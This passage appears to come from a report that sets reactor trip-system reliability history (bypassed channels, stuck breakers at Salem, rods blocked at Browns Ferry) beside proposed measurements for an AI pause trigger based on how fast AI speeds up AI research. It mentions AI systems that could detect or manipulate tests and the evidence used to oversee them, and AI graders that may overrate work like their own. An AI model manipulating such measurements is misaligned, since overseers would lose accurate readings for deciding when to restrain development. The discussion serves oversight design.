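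The NRC objected that it had "never" reviewed the design "as a three channel system". If one channel can stay out of service for months, the plant in effect has three channels, and the NRC wanted evidence that three were enough. The owners replied that the design was "a four-channel system with bypass" and that the NRC had already approved it as such.

As evidence, Enzinna and colleagues cite the licensing of Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1. In 1972 the plant's owner told the NRC's predecessor that the two-out-of-three voting that remains during a bypass fully met IEEE 279. In 1973 the regulator found the protection system acceptable after a review that included the control of bypasses. This shows that the regulator had considered the bypass feature, but not that anyone had considered a bypass lasting for months. The owner had described the feature as being for testing and maintenance.

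The owners also argued that technicians could repair most faults within 48 hours, but could not replace some temperature sensors until the reactor shut down, because those sensors are attached to the pressurized cooling system. Several of these sensors failed at Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, and could not be replaced until refueling. Under the NRC's condition, a plant in this position would have to run with one channel tripped until then.

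Enzinna and colleagues then compared the risk of a bypassed channel with that of a tripped one:

| | Failed channel bypassed | Failed channel tripped |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trips per demand, Davis-Besse design | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Missed trips per demand, Oconee design | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Spurious trips per year | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Core melts per year, Davis-Besse design | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
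| Core melts per year, Oconee design | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Unlike the figures for WCAP-10271, these figures isolate the effect of choosing between bypassing and tripping a channel, although for a failed channel rather than one under test. At Oconee, the choice made no visible difference to missed trips because breaker failures accounted for most of the total.

About half of the additional spurious trips came from false trips of a single channel. Four reactors recorded five of these between 1984 and May 1989, caused by a signal spike, loose connections and failed power supplies. None shut down a reactor, but each would have if another channel had already been tripped. From these events, the analysts calculated 0.23 extra trips a year. The other 0.21 came from the weekly tests of the trip breakers and their logic. Each test also puts the system halfway to a trip, so technicians would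 have to bypass the failed channel before the test and trip it again afterward. The analysts assumed that every such operation carried the same chance of an error that shuts down the plant.

Experience supports the estimate of spurious trips reasonably well, though five events are not many. The conclusion depends on the estimate of missed trips, which experience does not support well. Enzinna and colleagues assumed a 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ chance of a core melt after each spurious trip, so the extra 0.44 trips a year add 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ core melts a year. Bypassing a channel is safer than tripping it only if bypassing adds less than about 8 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of a missed trip. They estimated that it adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ at Davis-Besse, well below that limit. But the limit is less than 3 percent of the NRC's own estimate of the probability of a missed trip at these plants.

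Using the later data on shared failures in Combustion Engineering plants would reverse the result. With two variables available to trip the reactor, bypassing a failed channel instead of tripping it adds about 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of a missed trip, so tripping it would be safer. This comparison may be unfair to the Babcock and Wilcox design, which can combine votes on different variables and so has more ways to trip. But it shows that the owners' case depended on a very low estimate of the probability of a missed trip, the kind of estimate the NRC had said to treat with caution.

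Bypass remained an option in some form. According to the NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.3.1, Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* (2014), the standard specifications for Babcock and Wilcox plants typically have operators first bypass or trip one or two failed channels. The document also corrects an explanatory passage for the AP1000, which said that each function generally needed three working channels when the binding table required four. The revised passage says four, so the fourth channel is more than a spare, although operators may bypass a channel that fails.

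### Longer times in bypass

The limits for Westinghouse plants have loosened since WCAP-10271. In April 2003 the NRC approved another change to the standard test and repair times, based on a later Westinghouse report. The specifications the NRC approved for the South Texas plant, which has two Westinghouse reactors, let technicians bypass a channel for up to 12 hours for a test, compared with the 4 hours in WCAP-10271 for bypassing a failed channel while testing another. Operators have 72 hours to trip a failed channel, instead of 6. If the plant has permanent bypass equipment for that variable, they may bypass the failed channel in the meantime. Only one channel may be in bypass at a time, and tests take place at least every 92 days.

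Testing in bypass within the 12-hour limit adds little risk for a variable with four channels. If technicians used all 12 hours for every channel every quarter, the variable would have one channel in bypass for 192 hours a year, or 2.2 percent of the time. With the shared-cause estimates for Combustion Engineering bistables, this would add about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the average probability of a missed trip, an increase of about 6 percent.

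For a variable with three channels, the same practice would leave one channel bypassed for 144 hours a year, or 1.6 percent of the time. During those hours, a failure in either remaining channel could block the trip, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The average probability of a blocked trip would rise by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 60 percent. The real effect is probably far smaller, because most tests should take much less than 12 hours and another variable would often trip the reactor anyway. Still, the specifications apply the same time limits to variables with four channels and to coolant flow, which has three in each cooling loop.

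Bypass time limits are much shorter for the equipment that all the channels share. At South Texas, technicians may bypass one train of the automatic trip logic for up to 4 hours and one trip breaker for up to 2 hours, and only if the other train or breaker is working. Because there are only two trains, bypassing one leaves the automatic trip dependent on the other for every variable the system monitors.

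## Incidents in which redundant equipment failed or tripped needlessly

A short time limit on bypassing one trip breaker protects the plant only if the other breaker works. In February 1983, both breakers failed at Salem, a New Jersey plant with two Westinghouse reactors, although the measuring channels had voted correctly.

### Two stuck breakers at Salem

On February 25, 1983, Salem's Unit 1 was starting up when the water level in a steam generator fell to its trip setpoint. The voting logic sent a trip signal to both breakers, but neither opened, though either one could have stopped the reactor. The operators tripped it by hand 25 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). In the worst case, operators must do this within one minute to avoid core damage, according to Basdekas's *Regulatory Analysis for the Resolution of Generic Issue 115*. Unit 1 was at fairly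 low power, so the crew probably had more time.

NRC inspectors arrived the next day. Their questions led the plant's staff to re-examine a computer printout, which showed that both breakers had also failed on February 22 (Dircks, 1983, *Salem Restart Status Report*). The operators had tripped the reactor by hand that day too, and the staff had restarted the plant without noticing that the automatic trip had failed. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

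At Salem the automatic signal reached only the undervoltage mechanism of each breaker. The shunt trip coil responded only to a manual trip, which is why the operators' manual trip worked. When the undervoltage mechanism loses power, its lever has to lift a bar that releases the breaker. Inspectors found dirt, worn surfaces and too little lubricant, all of which add friction. A laboratory measured the force needed to lift the bar on six Salem breakers. Five needed 28 to 30 ounces, within Westinghouse's expected maximum of 31, but one needed 38. Westinghouse had never set a minimum for the force the undervoltage mechanism had to supply.

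The plant had done no preventive maintenance on these breakers since installing them. On January 6, 1983, one breaker at Unit 2 stuck during a real trip. Technicians supervised by a Westinghouse representative then cleaned and lubricated its undervoltage mechanism and those on all the Unit 1 breakers. The work orders classified the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review, and it didn't follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The NRC listed corrosion from improper lubrication that January among the possible causes of the February failures. If so, the repair helped spread the problem to both breakers.

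Independent failures cannot plausibly explain what happened. Even if each breaker had failed once in ten demands, the chance of both failing on two given occasions would be one in 10,000. There had also been warnings before these incidents. Another Unit 2 breaker failed a test in August 1982, and *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions earlier reports of one breaker failing in a pair. A single stuck breaker doesn't prevent a trip, so it is easy to treat the failure as a routine repair.

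The NRC staff considered wear from frequent use, made worse by poor lubrication, the most probable cause. Tests add to this wear. Meyer (1988), in *Nuclear Plant Aging Research on Reactor Protection Systems*, found that they account for a significant number of the trips protection equipment goes through. The formula h × T / 2 assumes that the rate of hidden faults, h, does not depend on how often technicians test. But if each test wears the part, h rises as the interval between tests, T, gets shorter, and beyond some point more testing makes the breaker less reliable.

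### Changes after Salem

Salem fitted new undervoltage mechanisms, which the vendor tested 25 times before installation and the plant tested another ten times on the breakers. The NRC's *Issue 75* sets out the wider requirements of July 1983. Plants had to analyze unplanned shutdowns before restarting, test safety equipment after maintenance, and test the breakers' two opening mechanisms separately. Westinghouse and Babcock and Wilcox plants also had to connect the automatic trip signal to the shunt trip coil.

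These measures address the failure well. A proper review of the February 22 trip would have kept the plant shut down, and an automatic signal to the shunt trip coils would probably have opened the breakers. But both trip mechanisms act on the same breaker, so a mechanical jam in it can stop both from working.

An NRC task force also recommended a diverse scram system for Westinghouse reactors, which is a second way to shut down using different equipment. W. Kerr, a safety adviser, asked at an NRC meeting how this recommendation fit a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. A second system would have helped at Salem if the plant had not neglected it too.

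The final rule on ATWS, 10 CFR 50.62, required a diverse scram system, which is a second automatic shutdown system, at Combustion Engineering and Babcock and Wilcox plants. It did not require one at Westinghouse plants, although Westinghouse breakers had failed at Salem. According to Basdekas, the NRC's analysis had not shown that the benefits for Westinghouse plants would justify the cost of all the proposed equipment. Those plants had to install only a separate system that stops the turbine and starts the backup water supply to the steam generators, which limits the harm from a missed trip but does not insert the rods.

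Later records support Kerr's emphasis on maintenance. The NRC study found no continuing sign in Combustion Engineering plants of the dirt, wear and poor lubrication that had affected breakers in the early 1980s, and it attributed this to better maintenance. Those plants had always had an automatic shunt trip, so adding one cannot explain the improvement.

### Water in the way of the rods at Browns Ferry

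At Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, the fault lay even further from the measuring channels. On June 28, 1980, operators tripped the reactor by hand from about a third of full power during a routine shutdown. The trip signal worked and the valves opened, but 76 of the 185 control rods, all on the east side of the core, stopped before they were fully in, according to the NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980). Getting every rod in took 14 minutes and, as the NRC's *Issue 41* records, two more manual trips and an automatic one.

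Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, traced the problem to too little space for the water that each rod drive pushes out as its rod rises. The water flows into large pipes called the scram discharge volume, which must be nearly empty before a trip. Each side of the core has its own set of pipes, and the two sets together hold about 600 gallons. A full stroke displaces about 0.75 gallons per rod, not counting leakage. Lanik estimated that the east side had only about 40 gallons of free space at the first trip, or roughly 0.4 gallons per rod.

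The timing supports this explanation. After earlier trips, water had taken 42 to 54 seconds to reach the level switches in a tank downstream. This time it took 19 seconds, which suggests the east pipes were already almost full. Between trips, operators let the pipes drain for 93 seconds and then 53 seconds, and each time the rods moved about as far as the newly drained space would allow.

The tank had four level switches, which were supposed to trip the reactor before the pipes became too full. The tank was on the west side, and the east pipes drained into it through about 150 feet of narrow pipe. Water could leave the tank faster than it arrived, so the east pipes could fill while the tank stayed nearly empty. All four switches could therefore have worked perfectly without tripping the reactor in time. A switch in the east pipes might have helped, but a fifth switch in the same tank would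 not have.

Investigators never established why the water had collected. The most likely cause was a blockage in a drain or vent line, which the first trip or the later inspections may have cleared. The NRC first required plants with similar systems to check for water and then ordered continuous monitoring at 16 of them. Browns Ferry installed ultrasonic detectors on the pipes. For the permanent design, the NRC required a connection wide enough for the level instruments to respond before the pipes were too full.

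The investigation also found a second way the pipes could fill. If the air pressure that holds the rod drives' outlet valves shut falls partway, the valves can leak without moving the rods. If each of the 185 drives leaked 2 gallons a minute, the pipes would fill in less than two minutes. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to add an automatic trip on low air pressure.

The Idaho engineers' alpha factors would not capture the Browns Ferry failure, because the rod drives were sound but had nowhere to discharge their water. An analyst would have to include the shared pipes in the fault tree, and would need to know beforehand that the pipes can fill unnoticed.

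### Maintenance that disabled both driver cards

Basdekas describes five failures of single undervoltage driver cards, the parts that contribute most to missed trips in the Idaho estimate for Westinghouse plants. Westinghouse attributed the failures to poor maintenance and testing practices, in which people accidentally short-circuited a breaker's undervoltage coil, damaging a transistor on the card. The damaged transistor conducts all the time, so it can keep the coil powered after the channels have voted to trip.

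In July 1985 Westinghouse recommended new test procedures and a card with a fuse. If the coil shorts, the fuse blows and opens the breaker, which reveals the fault. The fuse would have prevented four of the five failures. An informal NRC survey found that at least seven of 37 plants had installed or were installing the new cards, while most of the others had changed only their procedures.

In 1989, maintenance disabled both cards at a Westinghouse plant while it was shut down. Staff found the fault before the plant returned to power, but if they had missed it, only a manual trip would have worked. The NRC reports that the card's design and the maintenance procedures have since improved, but it still predicts that shared card failures will dominate. That prediction is supported by a real event, unlike the corresponding estimate for the Combustion Engineering control relays.

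Basdekas compared six ways to make the Westinghouse trip more reliable. The costs below are per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed.

| Change | Cost per plant | Cost per person-rem, automatic trip only | Cost per person-rem, with manual trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driver card with a fuse | $50,000 | $470 | $7,750 |
| Relays that duplicate the card | $81,000 | $616 | $10,048 |
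| Fusible link that works independently of the breakers | $132,000 | $843 | $981 |
| Separate relay logic | $1,084,000 | $3,250 | $48,299 |
| Second shunt trip coil in place of the undervoltage mechanism | $201,000 | No benefit | No benefit |
| Different type of switch in place of one breaker and its spare | $243,000 | $1,120 | $1,772 |

A manual trip avoids the driver cards but still depends on the breakers. Improving the cards is therefore worth much less if operators are likely to trip the reactor themselves, while the value of a fusible link hardly changes. Likewise, in the Idaho study of operating records, the driver cards no longer dominate once a manual trip is included, and shared breaker failures become the largest contribution, at 29 percent.

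The second shunt trip coil would have made core damage more likely, even with a capacitor for backup power. It would have replaced a mechanism that opens the breaker when it loses power with one that needs power to open it. The NRC required none of the six changes. The fusible link cost just under the usual limit of $1,000 per person-rem, but once Basdekas allowed for uncertainty, the average cost of every option was well above that limit.

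### The same program in every channel

Palo Verde, a Combustion Engineering plant in Arizona, uses digital core protection calculators to calculate the thermal margin. In 2005 the plant had to shut down because the calculators did not meet its license requirements. Nuclear Engineering International lists the plant's event report, dated October 10 of that year.

In Nuclear Engineering International, engineering consultant John Bickel describes the error. Originally, a detected sensor failure set off an alarm, and operators then tripped the channel. A software update made the calculator switch to a backup sensor instead. If the backup failed too, the program kept using the last good value indefinitely. The channel would then appear to be in service while using an old measurement, much like a channel with a stuck transmitter.

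Tests before the software's release missed the error. A software review found it after the program had run for more than 2,700 hours. The error could block a trip only if several sensors had failed and the plant then needed that part of the trip system. Neither happened, so the shutdown was a precaution.

Bickel estimated that an error of this kind adds 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of a missed trip, about two and a half times the Idaho estimate for the whole automatic system at Combustion Engineering plants. This increase is averaged over many years of operation. Bickel's figures imply a probability of about 1 in 150 while the faulty program was installed. Both numbers apply only to trips that depend on the calculators, and a trip on high pressurizer pressure, for example, could still have worked.

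Bickel nevertheless concludes that software is a minor problem. Bickel (2008), in *Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience*, counted 141 events involving digital protection systems at seven plants, 26 of them with a shared cause. The later article extends the count to 40 shared-cause events, only one of them a hidden software error. Most of the others involved familiar problems such as wrong calibration or setpoints.

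One event is too few for a reliable rate, and the count leaves out errors that nobody has found. Hidden design errors also occur in relay logic. After Millstone 1 had been running for about ten years, an analyst found that its relay logic for emergency cooling would have sent water to a broken pipe loop instead of an intact one.

### False votes during tests

Enzinna and colleagues counted five false votes at Babcock and Wilcox plants, or 0.23 a year per reactor. None of them shut down a reactor, but they are useful evidence on spurious trips.

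This is far below the rate used in the earlier tables, where one false vote per channel per year, with four channels for each of ten variables, would mean 40 a year. If the true rate is about 170 times lower, testing in the tripped state would cause about 170 times fewer extra spurious trips. In the earlier example with two variables and shared causes, it would add about 25,000 spurious trips for each missed trip it prevented, instead of 4.4 million. Two million spurious trips would do as much harm as one missed trip, so leaving the channel tripped would be the better choice.

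Bypassing would again be better if testing made false votes at least 80 times as common as they are at other times. That is possible, since technicians handle the equipment during tests, and Meyer found that operator and maintenance errors were the leading cause of failure events in trip systems. But Meyer's ranking covers failures in general, and these records don't give the rate of false votes during tests, on which the case for testing in bypass heavily depends.

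An analyst needs to know the state of every channel at the time of a spurious trip to judge whether a bypass would have prevented it. Bypassing the tested channel would have prevented a trip caused by one false vote from the other channels, but not a trip caused by two. Loose terminology can obscure a channel's state. Meyer, for example, describes a faulty channel as bypassed but gives the resulting logic as one-out-of-three, which applies when the channel is tripped.

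### From event reports to rates

Event reports are much better evidence of how protection systems fail than of how often they fail. For one Babcock and Wilcox plant, Meyer found about 31 maintenance requests for the protection system over four and a half years, but only nine events in the reports sent to the NRC. Not every request involved a failure, but a failure rate based on the reports alone could still be much too low. Serious failures can also go unrecorded. If Salem's breakers had opened on February 25, the records might still list the February 22 failure as an ordinary manual trip.

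The few serious cases help test the early estimates. Adding Salem's two failures to the 110,000 trips behind the Electric Power Research Institute's 1976 estimate raises it from 7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or to 9 × 10⁻⁶ if the failures count as one because they had the same cause. Both figures are somewhat too high because they leave out successful trips after 1976, but they are proportionally closer to the NRC's 3 × 10⁻⁵ than to the institute's estimate. An analyst would also have to decide how to count Browns Ferry, where well over half the rods went in at the first attempt.

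The NRC still lacks a routine way to collect the necessary data for digital systems. In June 2026, its *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* recommended that the agency consider adding digital failures to the database it uses for other plant equipment.

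## Measurements that could feed an AI pause trigger

Reactor designers know which quantities indicate a dangerous condition in the core, and they can install four transmitters for each one. The designer of an AI pause trigger must first choose what to measure. One such trigger could fire when AI speeds up AI research past a set rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has a threshold of this kind in its safety policy, and in late 2026 outside researchers found that the company was very close to it.

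### Thresholds in the developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that AI capabilities as a whole improve at double the normal rate and that it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

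Double the rate means making as much progress in one year as previously took two. In the policy's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and better methods make each unit three times as effective, so "effective" computing power grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

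OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used a different limit in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. One sign that self-improvement had reached the framework's most serious level was that developers produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. The operator of a plant with two such different setpoints for one variable would have to explain the difference.

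Reaching Anthropic's threshold no longer leads to a pause. Under the company's earlier policy, which had what Semafor describes as a binary trigger, Anthropic would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February. Crossing the threshold now calls for security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment tests and an externally reviewed report on the risks. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but after a security incident, not because a measured rate of progress had reached a limit.

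### A reading close to the setpoint

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the most direct measurement of the quantity in Anthropic's policy. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number.

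According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

A bistable with a setpoint of 2 would not vote at a reading of 1.9. But if the interval is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is 37 percent with the curve centered on 1.9, and 56 percent with it centered on the middle of the interval. The choice of analysis alone can also determine the vote, so a trigger's method of calculation would need to be fixed before the data came in.

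People who looked at much the same evidence reached different verdicts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on its own risks. In the public version, AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In the filing for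 its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The policy's wording allows some of this disagreement. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. One reader could say that this falls short of a doubling, and another that automation is a substantial part of the increase.

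The reading also arrived late, because METR published its review 113 days after July 15. At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in about seven months.

Outsiders without METR's access would have seen even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the publicly released models alone are compatible with one sudden jump and no lasting change in the rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models. The estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9 with more recent internal models. A channel that relies on public models would therefore tend to read low whenever developers hold back their strongest ones.

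### Research tasks that agents complete

OpenAI tracks how often its AI agents, programs that do multi-step work by themselves, complete tasks researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

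In September, OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published success rate is too high if agents fail more often on those tasks.

The measured success rate can also change when researchers delegate different tasks, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks did change between March and October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring rose from 40 to 60 percent, the overall success rate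 would rise from 47 to 57 percent with no improvement in the agents. Conversely, if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the rate may stay flat while the agents take on much more of the research.

A fixed mix of tasks would remove part of the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has published a list of over sixty tasks in AI research, grouped into six categories. OpenAI already uses the list to sort its agents' work. A trigger could give each category a constant weight, although tasks within a category could still become easier or harder.

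Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, whereas OpenAI reports the share of delegated tasks that succeed. OpenAI's figure could be high even if researchers delegate very little.

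### How long a task AI can finish

METR also estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time the task takes a person. The usual figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Import AI (2026) uses this estimate as one of its measures of how close AI research is to automation.

OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a similar rough calculation. The groups are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and success is assumed to fall along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. On these assumptions, the task length with a 50 percent success rate was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled roughly every five months. The March figure is less reliable because it is well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

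This estimate might differ from one based on a standard set of tests. Test tasks have clear instructions and definite scoring, while a researcher's request may depend on unfamiliar internal tools or on goals the researcher never wrote down. Models can therefore do better on tests than in daily work. Tests can also underestimate models' abilities once the models solve nearly all the long tasks in the set, because the set then cannot measure how much more the models could do.

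### Outside tests of AI research

Outsiders can run some tests without data from the developers. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many such tests show that agents can now make progress on research tasks with results that are easy to verify. These tasks are narrow, and AI research also includes work that is much harder to score. The article's two case studies of open-ended research gave early evidence that agents cannot yet do it.

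The reading can therefore depend on the kind of task. A channel based on easily verified tasks would overstate how much research agents can automate if the rest of research remained hard to automate. Open-ended tests cover more of what researchers do, but experts have to judge the results, which is slow and hard to repeat consistently. Two cases are also too few to show how fast agents are improving.

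Either kind of test can become unreliable once the solutions to its problems are public, because later models may have learned them in training and so score higher than they should. Regular testing would therefore require a steady supply of new problems whose solutions stay secret until the test is over.

### Code written and software released

Developers can count changes to their code almost immediately. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its main codebase. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

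A channel that counts code could overstate how much research has sped up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, so the count could keep rising while research sped up much less.

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and reading results. Even if coding took no time, output could at most double, because the other work would still take as long. A larger increase would mean that AI has also sped up the other work, or that people now write code they once would have considered not worth the trouble. This argument appears in the online discussion of a post in which Kwa uses Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

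The number of experiments run is a closer measure of research than the amount of code written. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But its available computing power had also grown, and OpenAI cautioned that such counts are easier to collect than to interpret.

### Computing power and spending

OpenAI values its agents' work at the prices it charges customers. By that measure, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day by October. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output of AI-generated text and code, measured in small units called tokens, grew more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

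These measure input. They will be too high if researchers let agents run on unproductive work, or if the company switches to a more expensive model that does the same job. They will be too low if a new model needs fewer tokens for the same task.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a pause trigger that monitored only this growth would probably have missed it.

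A narrow measurement can also show a slowdown that has not happened. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week their share of the computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training, fell by 59.2 percent. Use by other models rose by 17.2 percent and offset about 85 percent of the drop, which implies that total use fell by only about 2 percent. A channel that monitored only Astra would have indicated a sharp slowdown in research.

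The delays and the owners of the data vary:

| Measurement | Latest reading | Who holds the data | How soon it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Anthropic, with access for METR | About a week after METR's visit, which lasted eleven weeks |
| Delegated tasks of two to four hours | 46 percent completed | OpenAI | October's figure on November 18 |
| Open-ended research | Agents cannot yet do it, on the evidence of two case studies | Outside researchers | After each study |
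| Share of new code written by Claude | More than 80 percent | Anthropic | Could be daily, but Anthropic decides when to publish |
| Agent use per researcher | $2,400 a day | OpenAI | October's figure on November 18 |

### Different variables give different readings

These readings conflict only if they measure the same thing. Cotra explains how a doubling of overall progress relates to the speed of the researchers producing it.

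In the example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and better methods each contribute a factor of three a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, an 81-fold increase requires methods to contribute a factor of 27. That is three years of tripling in one year, so methods have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

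Progress in methods ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, research labor must become nine times as productive for methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, rising to about ten once new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

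Suppose the designers nevertheless gave both variables a setpoint of 2. When AI doubled researchers' productivity, methods would improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The channel for researchers' speed would vote long before the channel for capabilities, even if both were working perfectly. Matching a setpoint of 2 for capabilities would require a setpoint of about 9 for researchers' speed, but that conversion depends on a simple model that could easily be wrong.

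The poor results in open-ended research are also compatible with rapid progress. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. It can still save researchers a great deal of time by writing code, fixing faults and monitoring experiments. An operator who dismissed the poor results as a faulty reading, like one from a stuck transmitter, could be ignoring a correct measurement of something else. Under the coincidence rule in a Combustion Engineering plant, the poor results and the measurements of rapid progress would not count as votes on the same variable.

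A real second channel for Anthropic's threshold would have to measure the overall rate of progress independently. METR's estimate is only partly independent, because METR carried out its own analysis but used scores from Anthropic. This is more like connecting a second bistable to the same transmitter than installing a second transmitter. The second bistable can catch a mistake in the comparison with the setpoint but not an error in the signal.

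The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers uses more sources of data, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first would be a measurement error in Anthropic's scores, while the second would make the other developers' scores misleading.

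### Errors that several measurements could share

The companies that a trigger would restrain also control most of the data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to protect information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. This does not show that the published figures are wrong, but one company's decision could distort or cut off several channels at once.

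The same dependence affected Anthropic's previous report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case in February relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, none of them public. In an earlier version of the review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The informal report of a twelvefold speed-up deserves similar caution, even though it is close to Cotra's calculation.

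Different measurements may use the same tests. Once models approach the top score on a test, further progress hardly changes their scores, and every index that gives the test much weight will read low. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, which Import AI considers effectively the limit of what the test can measure. Some of the remaining failures may come from faults in the test; in part of ImageNet, a well-known collection of images, about 6 percent of the labels are wrong or ambiguous. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to their limits. If developers train their models to do well on the same popular tests, the indexes that rely on those tests will all read high instead.

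AI also does part of the measuring. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its agents' success, and Claude supplied some of the ratings for Anthropic's index of Claude's own work. METR also used Anthropic's models in its outside assessment, mostly for data analysis, and Anthropic provided them for free. If a model tends to overrate work like its own, several readings could be too high for the same reason. Anthropic warns in its policy that, at the threshold for automated research, much of the key evidence might be suspect because AI systems could have manipulated it.

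Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which could distort several measurements at once.

The alpha factors for reactor bistables came from hundreds of shared failures over many years. These measurements have no comparable record, so a designer can list the likely shared causes but cannot yet quantify any of them defensibly.

### Proposals that use more than one indicator

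In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says the world lacks such tools today.

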